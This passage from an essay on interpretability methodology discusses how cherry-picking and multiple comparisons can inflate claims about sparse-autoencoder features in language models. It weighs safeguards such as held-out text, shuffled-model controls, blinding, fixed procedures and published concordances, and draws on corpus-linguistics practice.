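A researcher who looked through 25 meaningless units could almost always find one that seemed meaningful. The 14% rate is uncertain because it comes from only four sets out of 29. The true rate could be as low as 4%, but the researcher would still have a 64% chance of finding one. The standard of proof matters at least as much. If only one of two readers has to see a pattern, the rate is 52%, and five sets would give at least one apparent pattern 97% of the time.

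The same arithmetic applies to labels. Suppose that ten candidate labels for a feature are all worthless, and that a scorer uses each to sort 20 passages, half of which activate the feature. Each label will get about ten right, but there is a 45% chance that at least one will get 14 or more. An analyst who keeps that label will report an accuracy of 70% or better for a label that is no better than chance. Methods that generate many wordings and keep the best, as NeuronScope does, need to score the winner again on passages that were not used to choose it.

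An analyst can also report how often a word appears in the top ten across all 240 rankings that the different settings produce, instead of showing only one ranking. A word that appears in 200 of the top-ten lists is a dependable collocate, while one that appears in six is probably there because of the settings.

### How well the safeguards work

Researchers have used language model features to test some safeguards against cherry-picking. They have applied others without measuring their effect, and have demonstrated the rest mainly on words.

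| Safeguard | What it limits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples from the whole range | Choice of examples | Tested on features: labels written from top examples miss more of the weaker firings |
| New text | Choice of label | Tested on features: 6% of those with high-scoring labels fired on at most half of new texts like their own examples |
| Controls with random parts | Treating any pattern as a discovery | Tested on features: partly random autoencoders scored almost as well as trained ones |
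| Random samples of features | Choice of features | Used for features |
| Blinding | Effects of the reader's expectations | Used for features |
| Fixed procedures | Choice of measures and cut-offs | Used for features: scores still change with the draw of examples |
| Recorded steps | Unreported changes of method | Demonstrated on words |
| Published concordances | Any choice that others can check | Used for features, with at least one corrected label |

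Testing on new text is the most useful safeguard for a single label, because a lucky or over-fitted label has no advantage on passages that nobody used to write or select it. Bricken and colleagues ran an even stricter test, in which Claude wrote labels from the text that activates each feature and then had to make predictions about output tokens, a different kind of data. But new text doesn't protect against a biased choice of features. If a paper presents only the ten features whose labels passed, all ten results may be correct and the overall impression still wrong.

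#### Controls

Controls address that problem better because they show what the same procedure finds when there is nothing to find. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries in each of the model's weight matrices and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical text, and the team found no interpretation of these that made much sense.

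The result of this control also depends on how researchers compare the two sets of features. A feature that fires only on "file" would get an almost perfect label, so an average label score could make the shuffled model look easy to interpret. Bricken and colleagues noticed the difference by reading the features, and they invite others to do the same. The comparison would be more convincing if someone labeled a mix of control and real features without knowing which were which.

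#### Blinding

Blinding is less effective when the scorer can guess where the passages came from. In Adam Jermyn's scoring, features and neurons differed so much that an experienced reader could often have guessed that a jumble of unrelated passages came from a neuron. Jermyn was one of the paper's authors, and if he expected features to be clearer, this might have influenced his scores, although it is hard to believe that it produced the whole gap. A reader from outside the team would have been a better choice.

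Suggested labels can also bias readers. Marchi and Taylor use the term "corroboration drive" for the tendency to keep looking for evidence that supports what one has already found. This tendency may explain why an expert in the DECODE study accepted the label "missing". An interface could prevent this by hiding the suggestions until readers have written their own label.

#### Fixed procedures

Automatic labelling treats every feature alike, which is a clear advantage over a person with a concordance. A researcher cannot widen the window for a favourite feature if a program sets the window for all of them. Bednarek and colleagues report that Baker recommended the same practice to linguists in 2009 and called it consistency.

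The researcher still chooses the program and may have tried several before settling on one. The usual remedy in machine learning is to develop the procedure on one set of features, freeze it, and report results only for another set. This is easy to do with corpus methods. An analyst might use 50 features to choose the measure, window and minimum count, then draw 200 new ones at random and publish whatever the procedure finds.

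The checklist by van der Ben and colleagues would be more useful if it also covered how the researchers chose the features and how many settings they tried.

#### Records and publication

Published papers rarely describe an analysis as it happened. Marchi notes that researchers move back and forth between steps and then describe them as one orderly sequence. FlexiConc's analysis tree keeps the selections and orderings that a paper would omit. But it records only the work done inside it, and an analyst can start a new tree and share only the last one. A record prevents hidden choices only if the analyst keeps every attempt or writes down the plan before reading any concordance lines.

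*Beyond the Gold Standard* (Eder and Lee, 2025) summarises a talk by Nathan Dykes, who argued that researchers doing this kind of analysis should account for subjectivity instead of treating it as a flaw to remove. This is persuasive for newspaper articles about masculinity, where several readings can be right at once, but it applies only partly to features. Two analysts can reasonably differ over whether to describe a feature by its collocates or by the attitude its lines convey, but not over whether it fires on "can't stop".

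Publishing every feature lets other people discover cherry-picking, though it does not prevent it. Bricken and colleagues published pages for all the features of 90 autoencoders, and recommend that readers use the random sort option to draw an unbiased sample and repeat the scoring. They also show every feature that is active on each token of 25 texts. This second view is valuable because the reader starts from an ordinary sentence instead of a feature, and sees all the features active on it, including dull and confusing ones.

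Grindrod used the published features this way when he looked up "growing" in *Moby Dick* and corrected the label about force and effort. One correction doesn't show how well publication works, and most pages probably never get such a careful reader. Bednarek and colleagues include making concordance lines and settings available in their checklist for researchers, but concede that they have not always done so themselves. They argue that journals and institutions need to support this work because individual researchers have little time for it. Copyright can also prevent researchers from publishing the text, but they could still publish the location of each firing so that anyone with access to the corpus could rebuild the lines.

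### When picking examples is legitimate

Some research depends on selecting particular features. Monitoring a model for one kind of behaviour requires the feature that responds to it. Someone exploring a new autoencoder will learn faster from striking features than from random ones, many of which may be obscure. Clarke and colleagues would probably not have found their group of features for web addresses in a small random sample.

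An existence claim doesn't need a random sample either, but its evidence must be strong enough to account for the number of features searched. Arabic script is more than 600 times as common where the Arabic feature fires as in the text as a whole, and searching 4,096 features would not produce that by luck. A pattern that two readers see in ten sentences is much weaker evidence. At the 14% rate for random sentences, about 570 of 4,096 random sets would have an apparent pattern, and the best few would look very good.

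Selecting examples is also legitimate when the aim is to disprove the claim. An analyst who searches for near misses is trying to make the label fail. One clear failure can be enough to refute a label meant to cover every case, however unusual the example. Marchi recommends that linguists make a habit of looking for counterexamples, and quotes colleagues who call this the "culture of the counterexample".

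Papers also need examples to explain their findings, and it is fine to choose clear ones. Marchi accepts this if they are "standard cherries", meaning that counts show them to be typical and the analyst has not ignored counterexamples. For features, a simple way to meet this condition is to score a random sample and print one example from near the top, one from the middle and one from near the bottom. Readers most need to see the middle example, which will often be disappointing.
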